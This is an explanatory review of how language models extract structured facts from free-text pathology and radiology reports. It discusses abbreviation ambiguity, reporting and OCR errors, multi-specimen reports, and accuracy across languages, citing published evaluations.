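# Free-text pathology and radiology reports as data for language models: noise, inconsistent terminology and the limits of reliability

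## What the reports contain and how models read them

In a pathology report, a pathologist, a doctor who identifies disease by studying cells and tissue under a microscope, describes a sample from a patient and gives a diagnosis. In a radiology report, a radiologist describes a patient's X-ray, CT or MRI images. Hospitals record most cancer diagnoses and imaging findings in these reports, and much of the text is ordinary prose. Large language models, programs that learn to interpret and produce language from large amounts of text, can now turn that prose into structured facts, such as a table with one row per patient and a column for tumour size. Researchers call this extraction, and each fact they want is a field.

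### Who writes the reports, and for whom

A pathologist writes the report for the treating doctor, who uses it to plan care, according to the College of American Pathologists' patient guide *How to Read Your Pathology Report*. According to the US National Cancer Institute's guide *Pathology Reports*, a typical report has a gross description (the size, weight and colour of the sample to the naked eye), a microscopic description and a final diagnosis. It may also have a comments section, where pathologists put the patient's history, earlier diagnoses, other possible diagnoses and tests that the laboratory has not finished. A surgeon who knows the patient can quickly sort out this information, but a program has to do it from the text alone.

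Many of these documents began as speech. *Exploring the interpersonal-, organization-, and system-level factors* (2012) describes physicians dictating reports to professional transcriptionists, often over automated telephone systems. Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, also mention direct typing and speech recognition. With any of these methods, two doctors can word the same fact differently. *Report Supervision* (2026), which uses a language model to collect tumour facts from reports, gives the example of a "malignant mass" in one report and a "lesion consistent with the patient's known pancreatic cancer" in another. The second wording makes sense only to someone who already knows about the cancer.

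### Free-text and synoptic reports

A free-text report is ordinary prose without fixed fields, while a synoptic report is a checklist of named items with set answers. The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, requires each item in a synoptic report to appear next to its answer, as in "Tumor size: 5.5 cm". Its *Definition of Synoptic Reporting* (2018) lists as unacceptable a kidney cancer report that states every required fact but does so in running sentences.

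Checklists make omissions less likely. *Synoptic reporting increases quality of upper gastrointestinal cancer pathology reports* compared 1,148 free-text and 1,311 synoptic reports from the Netherlands from 2012 to 2016. Only 56.4% of the free-text reports were complete, against 97.0% of the synoptic ones. The study was retrospective, so differences between the hospitals may explain part of the gap, though probably not most of it, given its size.

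Free text persists partly because synoptic systems take effort to set up and maintain, as Schaad, Berezowska and colleagues (2023) note in *Impact of template-based synoptic reporting on completeness of surgical pathology reports*. The College of American Pathologists also allows free text in some reports. In its *Cancer Protocols Frequently Asked Questions*, it asks for the synoptic format in at least 90% of reports on the main operation to remove a primary cancer, and exempts diagnostic biopsies. In breast cancer, however, the biopsy is the preferred sample for the receptor tests that guide initial treatment. Those results must appear in the report, but the accreditation rules do not specify their layout.

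Checklist reports still need normalisation, which maps different wordings to one standard value, because pathologists may word the answers as they like. In the College's accepted examples, a clear margin is "Uninvolved by carcinoma" in a thyroid report and "Free, 2cm radial" in a colon report. A breast example has "Previously performed" in place of the receptor result.

### The facts that matter for treatment

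Grade is a score for how abnormal the tumour cells look. Invasive breast cancer has spread from the ducts or lobules into surrounding breast tissue. *Protocol for the Examination of Biopsy Specimens from Patients with Invasive Carcinoma* (Allison, Krishnamurti and colleagues, 2026) recommends grading it with the Nottingham system. The pathologist gives one to three points each for the loss of normal tubular structures, the abnormality of the cell nuclei and the number of dividing cells. A total of 3 to 5 is grade 1, 6 or 7 is grade 2, and 8 or 9 is grade 3. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), which is still confined to the ducts, gets a separate nuclear grade from I to III. A sample that contains both invasive cancer and DCIS can therefore have two correct grades.

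Receptor status records whether a breast cancer tests positive for three proteins: the oestrogen receptor (ER), the progesterone receptor (PR) and HER2. ER and PR let hormones stimulate the cancer's growth. Allison and Krishnamurti (2025) report in *Template for Reporting Results of Biomarker Testing* that 75% to 80% of invasive breast cancers are ER-positive. Patients with these cancers can benefit from endocrine therapy, such as tamoxifen, while patients with ER-negative cancers generally do not. HER2 is a growth-related protein that 10% to 20% of breast cancers produce in excess, and patients who test positive can be treated with drugs that target it. Laboratories report ER and PR as the percentage of cancer cells that stain. They report HER2 as a staining score from 0 to 3+ and use a gene test for borderline cases.

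Stage describes how far a cancer has spread. The TNM system has one category for the primary tumour (T), one for nearby lymph nodes (N) and one for distant metastases (M). In breast cancer, stage also depends on grade and receptor status. The tables in the National Cancer Institute's *Breast Cancer Treatment (PDQ®)* put a T2 N0 M0 cancer in clinical stage IB if it is grade 1, positive for ER and PR, and negative for HER2, but in stage IIB if it is grade 3 and negative for all three receptors. Misreading the grade or a receptor result can therefore make the stage wrong too. A pathology report alone is also rarely enough to determine the stage, because only the doctor managing the case has the scans and examination findings as well.

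The margin is the edge of the tissue the surgeon removed, and it is positive if it contains cancer cells. After breast-conserving surgery, a positive margin doubles the risk that cancer returns in the same breast and often leads to a second operation. Lymph node status describes whether nearby nodes contain cancer. The National Cancer Institute calls the status of the armpit nodes the most important predictor of outcome in breast cancer, and doctors use it when choosing further treatment.

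### An example report

This invented breast biopsy report shows how these facts can appear together:

> 1. R breast core bx, 10:00: invasive ductal carcinoma, Nottingham grade 2 (3+2+1).
> 2. DCIS also present, nuclear grade 3.
> 3. ER 5%, weak. PR negative.
> 4. HER2 2+ on IHC, ISH pending.
> 5. Hx of L breast ca 2014, ER positive, HER2 negative.

Here "bx" means biopsy, "Hx" means history and "ca" means cancer. IHC, or immunohistochemistry, is the staining test for the protein. ISH, or in situ hybridisation, counts copies of the HER2 gene. For the current invasive cancer, the correct values are:

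| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Side | Right |
| Grade | 2 |
| ER | Low positive (5%) |
| PR | Negative |
| HER2 | Equivocal, further test pending |
| Margin | Not stated |
| Lymph node status | Not stated |

Line 5 can mislead a model because its clear "HER2 negative" refers to a different cancer, in the other breast, twelve years before the date of this example (2026). Similarly, the grade 3 in line 2 belongs to the DCIS. The last two fields need the value "not stated" rather than "absent" or "negative", because the report contains nothing about them.

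### Extraction, step by step

Mallick and Roy (2026), in *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?*, tested models on 1,113 free-text reports of mouth cancer from one Indian hospital. They began with a list of 25 fields and the values allowed in each. For the generative models, they wrote one prompt, a set of written instructions that defined every field. The model received this prompt with a report and returned its answers in JSON, a text format that pairs each field name with a value. A program then compared every answer with a reference standard, the set of answers taken as correct. This was a clinical database whose entries a clinician and a pathologist had checked against the reports.

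"Not stated" counted as a valid answer. This mattered because 370 of the reports gave no depth of invasion, and any number entered for that field in those reports was an error. The best model, GLM-5.3-flash, run in October 2026, got 98.6% of all values right, but it got all 25 fields right in only 73.3% of reports. The researchers had excluded 58 reports that stated fewer than five of the 25 facts, which removed some of the poorest documentation from the test.

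Other teams vary the steps. *Report Supervision* also asks the model for a justification and a supporting quotation, so that a person can trace an answer to its source. Pijanowski, Mezgueldi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Extraction of Unstructured Post-SBRT Toxicity Data from Radiology Reports*, asked Llama 3.3 70B four questions about 160 follow-up scan reports from lung cancer patients. They let the model answer "maybe" when asked whether the cancer had progressed, but only yes or no when asked about lung scarring and rib fractures.

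Early systems read reports with keyword rules, which search for fixed patterns of characters and fail when a doctor uses another phrase. Later classifiers, built on the 2018 language model BERT, learn from reports that people have annotated, then assign a label or mark the words that contain an answer. Generative models write the answer and can extract a new field when given a description of it. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values* (2026), keyword rules detected 73% of the measurements in Portuguese heart reports, while the generative model GPT-OSS detected 88%. Older methods can still do well on regular text. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* (Shankar, Sundar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine breast cancer studies and found the highest accuracy, 97.4%, for PubMedBERT, a BERT-type model, on synoptic reports.

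In zero-shot use, the model gets instructions and a report but no worked examples. Few-shot use adds a few examples to the prompt; Spaanderman and colleagues used three. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by training it on annotated reports. This can make up for a model's small size. In one study in the review by Shankar and colleagues, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B reached 91.5% accuracy, against 84.0% for the much larger GPT-4 in zero-shot use. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026. Fine-tuning requires annotation work, and the model may adapt too closely to one hospital's style.

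### Counting the errors

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, can hide failure on a rare finding. Mallick and Roy also tested Tev1 4B, a small model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. Only 33 of their reports had an involved (positive) margin. The counts below follow from the sensitivity and specificity that they published:

| | Margin involved in reference standard | Margin not recorded as involved |
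|---|---:|---:|
| **Tev1: involved** | 16 | 3 |
| **Tev1: any other answer** | 17 | 1,077 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases that the model finds: 16 of 33, or 48%. Specificity is the share of the remaining reports that it correctly leaves out: 1,077 of 1,080, or 99.7%. Precision is the share of its positive answers that are right: 16 of 19, or 84%. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

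F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model's F1 score for identifying involved margins is 0.62. Its accuracy is 98.2%, although it missed more than half of the involved margins. A program that never answered "involved" would have an accuracy of 97.0%. F1 reveals the poor performance that accuracy hides, but it combines missed cases and false alarms into one score. *Prompt, Plan, Extract* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.893 for zero-shot extraction from lung pathology text with GPT-OSS-20B, but readers also need precision and recall to know which error is more common.

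### What the extracted facts are for

Cancer registries, which collect data on cancer cases across a population, and researchers who study treatments and outcomes need these facts in a standard form. Trained staff traditionally read the reports and enter the values by hand. Shankar and colleagues cite error rates of 5% to 20% even among experienced staff, so manually entered values are an imperfect standard for judging models. The obvious advantage of using a model is speed. In *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026), Llama 3.1 processed about 120 Dutch reports an hour on two graphics processors.

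Developers also use extracted facts to train other models. Training a program to find tumours on CT scans takes thousands of scans with known answers, and the matching reports are an easy source of those answers. *Report Supervision* uses reports this way. Developers can also test a trained image model by comparing its output on each scan with the finding extracted from the report. Extraction errors in the training data teach the model something false, and errors in the test data can cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

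## Abbreviations, reporting errors and text about other specimens or dates

Some extraction errors start in the report rather than the model. An abbreviation may have several meanings, a doctor may have dictated the wrong side, or scanning software may have turned a letter into a digit. An accurate report can also lead to errors if it describes a second sample or an earlier cancer, because the model may extract a value that belongs to the wrong one.

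### Abbreviations with several meanings

In a hospital note, "PE" can mean pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lung) or physical examination. Working out which meaning applies from the surrounding words is called sense disambiguation. A program that searches notes for blood clots and treats every "PE" as an embolism will wrongly diagnose one in a patient whose note contains "PE normal".

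The frequency of an abbreviation's meanings matters as much as their number. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) gives the example of "CCS", which can stand for cubic centimetres or for the Canadian Cardiovascular Society score, a measure of severity in heart disease. Fewer than 0.1% of mentions refer to the score, so a program that mistook 1% of the cubic-centimetre mentions for scores would return ten or more false scores for every real one.

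In cancer pathology, pN1 means that cancer has reached nearby lymph nodes, while Pn1, which differs only in capitalization, means that it has invaded the tissue around a nerve. *Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data* (2025) found that models often confused the two. Some returned pN1 for reports that contained Pn1 but gave no lymph node status. The correct value was "not stated", so the error added lymph node spread to the patient's record. Converting text to lower case, a common cleaning step in older systems, makes the two codes identical.

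### Why rare meanings are hard

In *PLACID*, Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell (2026) tested detection (finding the abbreviation) and expansion (writing it out in full) with small models that a hospital can run on its own computer, which keeps patient data on site. They also counted "overshadowed" cases, in which the correct meaning is not the most common one in the collection. Suppose "MS" appears in 100 sentences and means multiple sclerosis in 80, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) in 15 and morphine sulfate in 5. A model that always answers "multiple sclerosis" gets 80 right without using the context, but all 20 overshadowed cases wrong.

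On 2,026 sentences with one abbreviation each, Apple's on-device model had the best detection score, 0.988. The best expansion score was only 0.655, from Mistral 7B. Models with extra medical training scored about 0.81 on expansion, but they were tested on a larger set of 6,299 sentences and were given the abbreviation along with the sentence, so medical training may not explain the whole improvement.

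The expansion scores measure word overlap, not the share of correct answers, so "pulmonary oedema" in place of "pulmonary embolism" would earn partial credit although it is a different diagnosis. Only 6.2% of the smaller set and 9.7% of the larger one were overshadowed, which means the correct meaning was not the abbreviation's most common one. A program that always chose the most common meaning could therefore get about 90% of the larger set right, so the averages are weak evidence of how well the models handle rare meanings. The models also sometimes gave 98% confidence to a wrong expansion, so their confidence was not a reliable warning of errors.

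The sentences also came from PubMed abstracts, not patient notes. Chopard, Corcoran and Spasić (2024) point out in *Word sense disambiguation of acronyms in clinical narratives* that doctors commonly use abbreviations in notes without defining them. Their system had an F1 of 95% on abstracts and 74% on radiology reports. The tasks differed, since the system also had to find the possible meanings itself on the radiology reports, but the drop suggests that results on abstracts are too optimistic for hospital text.

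Models learn abbreviations mainly from public text, which often lacks hospital shorthand. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) counted how often abbreviations appeared with their medical meaning in large public training collections. Models were more accurate on abbreviations that appeared more often in those collections. "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) appeared 10,766 times in one hospital's discharge notes but only 12 times with that meaning in Dolma, a web collection. Every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on it.

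Larger models tend to understand hospital shorthand better. On 100 questions about it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96%, Llama 3.3 70B 83%, and models with 7 billion parameters between 50% and 54%. The strongest of these models dates from October 2024, so unfamiliar abbreviations are probably a minor problem for the best models of late 2026. They are a bigger problem for hospitals whose privacy rules limit them to small local models.

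### Abbreviations in real patient notes

*Embedding-Based Acronym Disambiguation Supported by Large Language Models in German Clinical Narratives* (Kugic, Schulz and Kreuzthaler, 2025) uses 500 excerpts from Austrian hospital notes, each about 100 characters long and containing "AP", "HT" or "VA". GPT-4 chose the right meaning in 65% of them, compared with 98% on a set of English notes. A second method, which matched each excerpt to artificial examples written by GPT-4o, reached 69%, too small a gain to rule out chance. The GPT-4 scores came from the group's earlier work. According to Aithal and colleagues, that work covered English, German and Portuguese and also tested GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models.

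Language alone does not explain the gap between 65% and 98%. The German test used only three abbreviations, all highly ambiguous. The English notes sometimes include the full term, and Jia and colleagues found an excerpt with "enterocutaneous fistula" written out shortly before "EC fistula".

Usage also varies between hospitals. Sung, Hu and Chen (2024), in *Disambiguating Clinical Abbreviations by One-to-All Classification*, trained BlueBERT, an older medical model, on notes from Minnesota and tested it on 998 sentences from a neurology department in Taiwan. The model interpreted "ER" correctly 97.9% of the time, "DM" 62.1% of the time and "PA" never. The correct meaning of "PA" was among the options the model had learned, but it always chose another. After the researchers added five documents from the Taiwanese hospital to the training data, accuracy on "PA" rose to 100%. A few local examples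 can evidently fix an error that is hard to see in a high average score. The result for "ER" would not apply to breast pathology, where it means oestrogen receptor, not emergency room.

### When the report itself is wrong

If a doctor dictates "left" instead of "right", a spelling checker won't flag the error. Speech recognition software also adds mistakes, including when doctors mix Chinese and English. A model that accurately extracts the mistaken "left" puts a false fact in the database. An accuracy test will usually miss the error, because the annotators read the same report and also record "left".

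Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, measured how common reporting errors are. Two senior radiologists read 95,582 X-ray, CT and MRI reports from one Chinese hospital and found at least one error in 4.6% of them. These errors had survived an earlier check, as a senior doctor had already reviewed every report in routine work. The study sorted them into five types, and each can affect extraction differently:

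| Error type | Example | Possible effect on extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The conclusion mentions a lung nodule that the findings do not describe | The answer depends on which section the model uses |
| Inconsistency | The findings describe a clear fracture line, but the conclusion rules out a definite fracture | Fracture recorded as absent |
| Wrong side | A fracture of the right shin bone appears as left | Side recorded as left |
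| Wrong word | A typing error replaces part of a medical term | Finding missed or misnamed |
| Other | 5 mm appears as 5 cm | Size ten times too large |

The radiologists did not have the scans, so they could not detect a tumour that the original doctor had missed, or a report that consistently named the wrong side. The 4.6% therefore leaves out some of the most dangerous errors, but it includes trivial ones, such as a misnumbered list, that would not change any extracted value.

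### Whether models can find these errors

Wang and colleagues first compared five models on 10,000 of the reports. Alibaba's Qwen3 did better than DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 4, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they then ran it on the full set. It flagged 99% of the reports that contained an error, and 90% of the reports it flagged had one. It did worse on contradictions than on typing and formatting errors, and a quarter of its alerts about contradictions were wrong.

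Qwen3 and three radiologists also checked 300 reports, each with at least one error, for a total of 335 errors. Qwen3 identified 96% of the errors. The radiologists, who had ten, six and three years of experience, identified 67%, 53% and 45%. This comparison probably understates the radiologists' ability. An answer counted only if it named the right type of error, so a radiologist who noticed a contradiction but called it an omission got no credit. The radiologists also had no access to the scans or the patients' records, which they would have in normal work.

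Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, got a much more negative result with a very different test. They translated 256 reports from a German hospital into English and made four copies of each. They inserted one error into each copy: a wrong body location, a physically impossible finding, a contradiction about the diagnosis or an unsuitable recommendation. The models received a basic prompt with no examples. GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% of the 1,024 errors and Llama 3.3 70B detected 54.0%.

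Impossible findings were the hardest errors to detect, and GPT-4.1 caught 33.7% of those in MRI reports. One inserted error changed ordinary calcifications in the brain to "metal calcifications", which a radiologist would immediately recognise as nonsense. GPT-4.1 also missed about half of the wrong locations in MRI reports, the kind of error that could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side of the brain.

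These studies differ in their models, prompts, languages and errors, so the gap between 99% and 66.5% does not show that either is wrong. Wang and colleagues studied real errors made by doctors, many of them simple slips. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues chose errors that could harm patients, including a type that hardly fits any of the categories in the Chinese study. They did not test radiologists, and they used no error-free reports, so their results do not include a false alarm rate.

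*Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the gap. The researchers gave eight models the same detailed prompt and the same 1,431 real errors, more than half of which were clinically significant. GPT-4 found 65% and DeepSeek-R1 found 89%, so the choice of model alone can change the detection rate by 24 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 also found 94% of the errors that the researchers inserted into English reports. Artificial errors are therefore not always harder to find, and the low scores of GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 probably have more to do with the models, the basic prompt and the kinds of error.

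In a smaller test, where readers only had to point out the error, DeepSeek-R1 found 83% of errors and radiologists found 78% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance. This seems a fairer estimate of how models compare with radiologists than the wide gap in the study by Wang and colleagues. The test may still favour DeepSeek-R1 slightly, because the researchers used it to suggest possible errors when preparing the answer key, although a senior radiologist made the final decisions.

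False alarms are the main practical obstacle to finding report errors with language models. In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's o3 on 1,000 American reports in which errors were rare. It flagged 192 reports, and only about 12 of the alerts were correct. When the model checked its own alerts in a separate step, the number of flagged reports fell to 88, of which about 14 had real errors. Roughly five out of six alerts were therefore still false.

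None of this protects an ordinary extraction system from errors in the report. The model is prompted to extract the side of the tumour but not to check whether that side is plausible, so even a model that is good at finding errors may copy them.

### Scanned pages

Older reports and reports from other hospitals often exist only as scanned pages, which optical character recognition (OCR) software converts into text before a language model reads them. Wiest, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *A software pipeline for medical information extraction with large language models*, used Llama 3.1 70B to extract cancer stage from 100 bowel cancer reports. They traced four errors to OCR. The software read "N1" as "N:", which removed the lymph node stage, and "MA" as "M1", the code for distant metastasis. It also changed "I/IV", a count of positive lymph nodes in Roman numerals, to "1/9". The language model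 then copied the wrong characters unchanged.

OCR errors seem to be uncommon in reasonably clear documents. *Leveraging large language models for structured information extraction from pathology reports* (2025) flagged 23 of 4,233 values from breast pathology reports, or about 0.5%, as suspected OCR errors. Old archives are harder to process with OCR. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract Prognostic Pathology Features in Ewing Sarcoma* (2026) used scans that hundreds of North American institutions had submitted over 21 years, and the OCR text was full of typing errors, stray symbols and broken formatting. Handwriting and rotated pages also make OCR harder, but *Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction* (2026) still relied on it for breast cancer reports with these problems.

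Newer models can read the image directly. *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives* (Neveditsin, Lingras and colleagues, 2025) compared eight systems on images of Indian pregnancy ultrasound reports with the kind of noise that smartphone cameras produce. Small models that accept images transcribed the reports more accurately than OCR software, but they could make errors that are harder to notice. "N:" is obviously damaged, but if a model guesses "N0" from a blurred character, the result looks like a valid stage.

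### Gaps left by de-identification

Before researchers share reports, they usually de-identify them by removing names, dates and other details that could identify the patient. This can also remove information that a model needs. Aithal and colleagues warn that heavy redaction often deletes the words that would clarify an abbreviation. Wang and colleagues removed each patient's sex, age and examination date. Without the patient's sex, neither a radiologist nor a model can detect that a report describes a prostate in a woman.

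Missing dates can make an old result look current. If software deletes the date from "HER2 negative on biopsy of 3 May 2014", the result could appear to refer to the present cancer. Automatic tools also remove too much. Wiest and colleagues tested their software on eight invented letters. One patient had the same surname as the doctor, and the software deleted both names. This mistake is harmless for most fields, but it would matter to a researcher who wanted to know which doctor made the diagnosis.

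### Several specimens in one report

A surgeon may send several tissue samples from one operation, and the pathologist often describes them all in one report. This invented example has three:

> A. L breast, 2:00: invasive carcinoma, grade 1.
> B. L breast, 9:00: invasive carcinoma, grade 3.
> C. L axillary node: negative for carcinoma.

If the extraction form has only one field for grade, a model can answer 1 or 3 and support either answer with an exact quotation. It could also take "negative for carcinoma" from the lymph node and apply it to the breast. Researchers can avoid both problems by asking for a separate set of values for each specimen. They then need a rule for combining these values for each patient, such as using the highest grade.

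Many tests leave out reports that describe more than one specimen, so their accuracy figures do not apply to a hospital's full archive. *Leveraging large language models for structured information extraction from pathology reports* set out to exclude such reports, but one was included by mistake, and the researchers dropped a value from the analysis because they could not tell which specimen it should describe.

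A similar problem occurs when a note mentions several tumours. *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes* (2026) tested how well a model could identify the part of the body doctors planned to treat. Some notes described both the tumour to be treated and others that doctors had found by chance. The model was 92.3% accurate, compared with 91.3% for a medical physicist and 97.1% for a radiation oncologist. In four of the model's eight errors, at least one of the two human readers had also made a mistake, so the notes contributed to the errors. The errors were still serious, because radiation aimed at the wrong place damages healthy tissue and leaves the cancer untreated.

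### History, earlier scans and addenda

Nearly every radiology report contains some text about the past. Of the 1,000 American reports that Kim and colleagues used, 998 had a section on the patient's history and 414 had a section comparing the scan with earlier ones. Doctors often copy the history from previous documents, so an old diagnosis can reappear in report after report. Comparisons can also cause errors, because a model that reads "nodule now 12 mm, previously 8 mm" might return the old size instead of the current one.

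One solution is to delete these sections before extraction. Kim and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, to keep only the findings and the conclusion. In their error detection task, this step alone raised the share of correct alerts from 6.3% to 7.9%, a small difference that could be due to chance. Deleting the sections might help more with extraction, where a model can confuse old values with new ones, but it also removes the background needed to understand phrases such as "the patient's known pancreatic cancer". For many fields, it is probably safer to keep the history and ask the model for the date of each value.

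An addendum is text that a doctor adds after signing the report, often because a test result has arrived. In the breast biopsy report in the previous section, HER2 was equivocal and the gene test was pending. If an addendum a week later confirms extra copies of the HER2 gene, the patient is now HER2-positive. A system that processed only the original report will still have the outdated value "equivocal" in its database, even though it extracted that value correctly.

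Appending an addendum to the report only partly solves the problem, because the model then has both results and must infer that the later one replaces the earlier one. Kim and colleagues had their small model merge any addenda into the findings and conclusion, which makes the report easier to read but can hide which result came last. Keeping the date of each addendum preserves that order. The system also has to reprocess the report whenever a new addendum arrives.

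## Reports in other languages and in mixed languages

Ambiguous abbreviations, dictation slips and outdated results occur in every language. When a report is not in English, a model also has to interpret local terms and word endings that were rare in its training text, and it often has to answer in English. Researchers have still published high accuracy figures for Dutch, German, Hungarian and Japanese reports. Most of these studies tested one language, or compared languages across different hospitals and diseases, so they provide little evidence of how much the language itself reduces accuracy.

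### What changes outside English

This invented line could come from a German breast biopsy report:

> Mamma-Ca rechts, G2, ER 90 %, HER2 Score 2+, FISH folgt.

"Mamma" is Latin for breast, "Score" is English, and FISH is the English abbreviation for one type of HER2 gene test. Only "rechts" (right) and "folgt" (to follow) are everyday German. A model with poor German could still extract the grade and the ER percentage, because those codes look the same in an English report, but it would need German to record the correct side and recognise that the gene test is pending.

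Word forms vary more in some languages than in English. Hungarian adds endings to nouns, so "máj" (liver) becomes "májban" (in the liver) and "májból" (from the liver). A keyword rule that looks for the whole word "máj" misses both. Dutch and German also join words, as in the Dutch "splinterinfarcten", a local name for small, streak-like areas of dead brain tissue.

Models have probably seen much less medical text in these languages. Few hospitals publish radiology reports, because someone might identify the patient or the doctor. *MOSAIC* (2025), which presents a language model for classifying radiology reports, lists chest X-ray collections in English, Spanish, French and Danish, and the Danish one is private. Training on local text helps when a hospital has enough of it. *The DRAGON benchmark for clinical NLP* covers 28 tasks on 28,824 Dutch reports. Models trained on four million Dutch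 clinical reports scored 0.770, against 0.734 for models trained on general text. Large general models may have made such training less important. According to *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports*, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have outperformed specially trained ones on 28 Dutch extraction tasks.

Many teams write the prompt and the field names in English and leave the report in its original language. The model has to extract and translate in one step, for example by turning the Dutch "bovenarm links" (left upper arm) into the permitted answer "Upper extremity". This seems to work better than translating the instructions into the report's language. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* tested GPT-4 and the open model Mixtral on descriptions of epileptic seizures in French,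 Spanish and Chinese. With English instructions, both models did about 2% worse than on English descriptions, a difference that could be due to chance. With translated instructions, Mixtral did 8% worse and GPT-4 1.4% worse. The task was diagnosis, so the figures may not carry over to extraction.

### Dutch, English and Czech reports

The broadest comparison comes from Spaanderman and colleagues, who ran 15 open-weight models on reports from the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic in 2025. They tried six prompting strategies with every model on seven sets of reports, which made 630 experiments. All the sets contain pathology reports except the brain MRI set. The table gives the top-ranked combination of model and prompt for each set:

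| Reports | Language | Number | Best model score | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Liver tumours | Dutch | 289 | 0.95 | Not measured |
| Bowel cancer spread to the liver | Dutch | 864 | 0.89 | Not measured |
| Brain MRI | Dutch | 947 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Melanoma | Dutch | 1,252 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Soft-tissue tumours | English | 300 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Soft-tissue tumours | Dutch | 327 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
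| Sarcoma | Czech | 80 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Each score is an average over all the fields in a set. For fields with fixed answers, the researchers used balanced accuracy, which gives rare values as much weight as common ones. For free-text fields, such as the name of the disease, they measured how close the model's answer was in meaning to the annotators' answer. A score of 0.76 therefore does not mean that 76% of the answers were right. The last column applies the same measures to pairs of annotators, so it shows how much they agreed with each other, not how often they were right. For this reason, a score of 0.76 for the model against 0.73 for the annotators does not show that the model is better than a person.

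The averages also hide large differences between fields. On the Czech reports, the best model scored 0.99 for invasion of blood vessels but 0.62 for necrosis (dead tissue in the tumour), although agreement between annotators was similar for both (0.87 and 0.88). With 80 reports, a few rare answers can change these scores a lot. The best scores are probably slightly too high in every set, because the researchers chose the best of 90 combinations using the same reports on which they measured it.

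Above about 4 billion parameters, model size made little difference. Models with more than 150 billion parameters averaged 0.78, while those with 40 to 150 billion and those with 4 to 40 billion both averaged 0.77. Mistral Small, with 24 billion, ranked first overall. Models with fewer than about 4 billion parameters averaged 0.57. Three models with extra medical training averaged 0.73, but two of them were built on Llama 3, which is older than most of the competing models, so this is weak evidence against medical training.

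Prompting had a larger effect. The most successful strategy was the prompt graph, which splits the task into a chain of small questions and skips those that earlier answers make irrelevant. For example, the model is asked for the size of a metastasis only if it has already found one. The prompt graph ranked first in 37 of 105 pairings of a model with a set of reports, and zero-shot prompting in only 6. Where the prompt graph ranked first, it improved on zero-shot prompting by an average of 12.7%. The average gain from few-shot prompting was 5.1%, although the paper's abstract gives 13% for both strategies. These averages appear to cover only the pairings in which the strategy ranked first, so a team that chose one in advance should expect a smaller gain. The prompt graph also took 37.6 seconds per report, compared with 4.5 seconds for few-shot prompting.

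The soft-tissue tumour sets do not isolate the effect of language. The researchers used the same English prompt and the same nine fields for both, changing only the language of the worked examples, and the best score was 0.06 lower in Dutch. But the English reports came from Leeds and the Dutch ones from Rotterdam, so the patients, pathologists and reporting habits also differed. One medical professional annotated the English reports, and two PhD students divided the Dutch ones between them. Agreement between annotators was also 0.05 lower on the Dutch reports, which suggests that those reports or fields were harder for people too. *Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries* describes the same obstacle in discharge summaries, where reporting conventions vary between hospitals and countries.

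The best model scored higher in Dutch than in English on the name of the disease (0.94 against 0.90) and about the same on the tumour's location, which would be surprising if it handled Dutch poorly. On grade, however, it scored 0.61 in Dutch and 0.83 in English. The annotators agreed almost equally well in both languages, so harder reports do not easily explain the gap. It might come from local ways of writing the grade or from the mix of grades in each hospital, since balanced accuracy is sensitive to rare values.

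The Czech set is even less comparable, because it covers different fields and had nine annotators. The strongest evidence against a large effect of language comes from the Dutch sets alone. Their scores range from 0.70 to 0.95, a spread four times as wide as the gap between Dutch and English, so the choice of disease and fields matters more than the language.

### Two tasks on the same German reports

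*Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* (Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, compared five open-weight models with people on 300 German scan reports from a Swiss hospital. For each report, the models had to determine which parts of the body contained metastases and whether the cancer was responding to treatment. A model would count as matching people if its accuracy was less than 5 percentage points below theirs, after allowing for chance.

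All five models met this standard for metastases. The best, gpt-oss-120b, was 97.6% accurate, compared with 98.4% for the human coders. No model met it for treatment response, where gpt-oss-120b was 78.3% accurate and the coders 86.0%.

The accuracy for metastases is less reassuring than it looks because only 193 of the 2,634 answers were "present", so a program that always answered "absent" would have been 92.7% accurate. The published precision and F1 score imply that gpt-oss-120b found about 75% of the metastases and the human coders about 91%. Llama 3.3 70B instead reported too many metastases, and about a third of those it reported were false.

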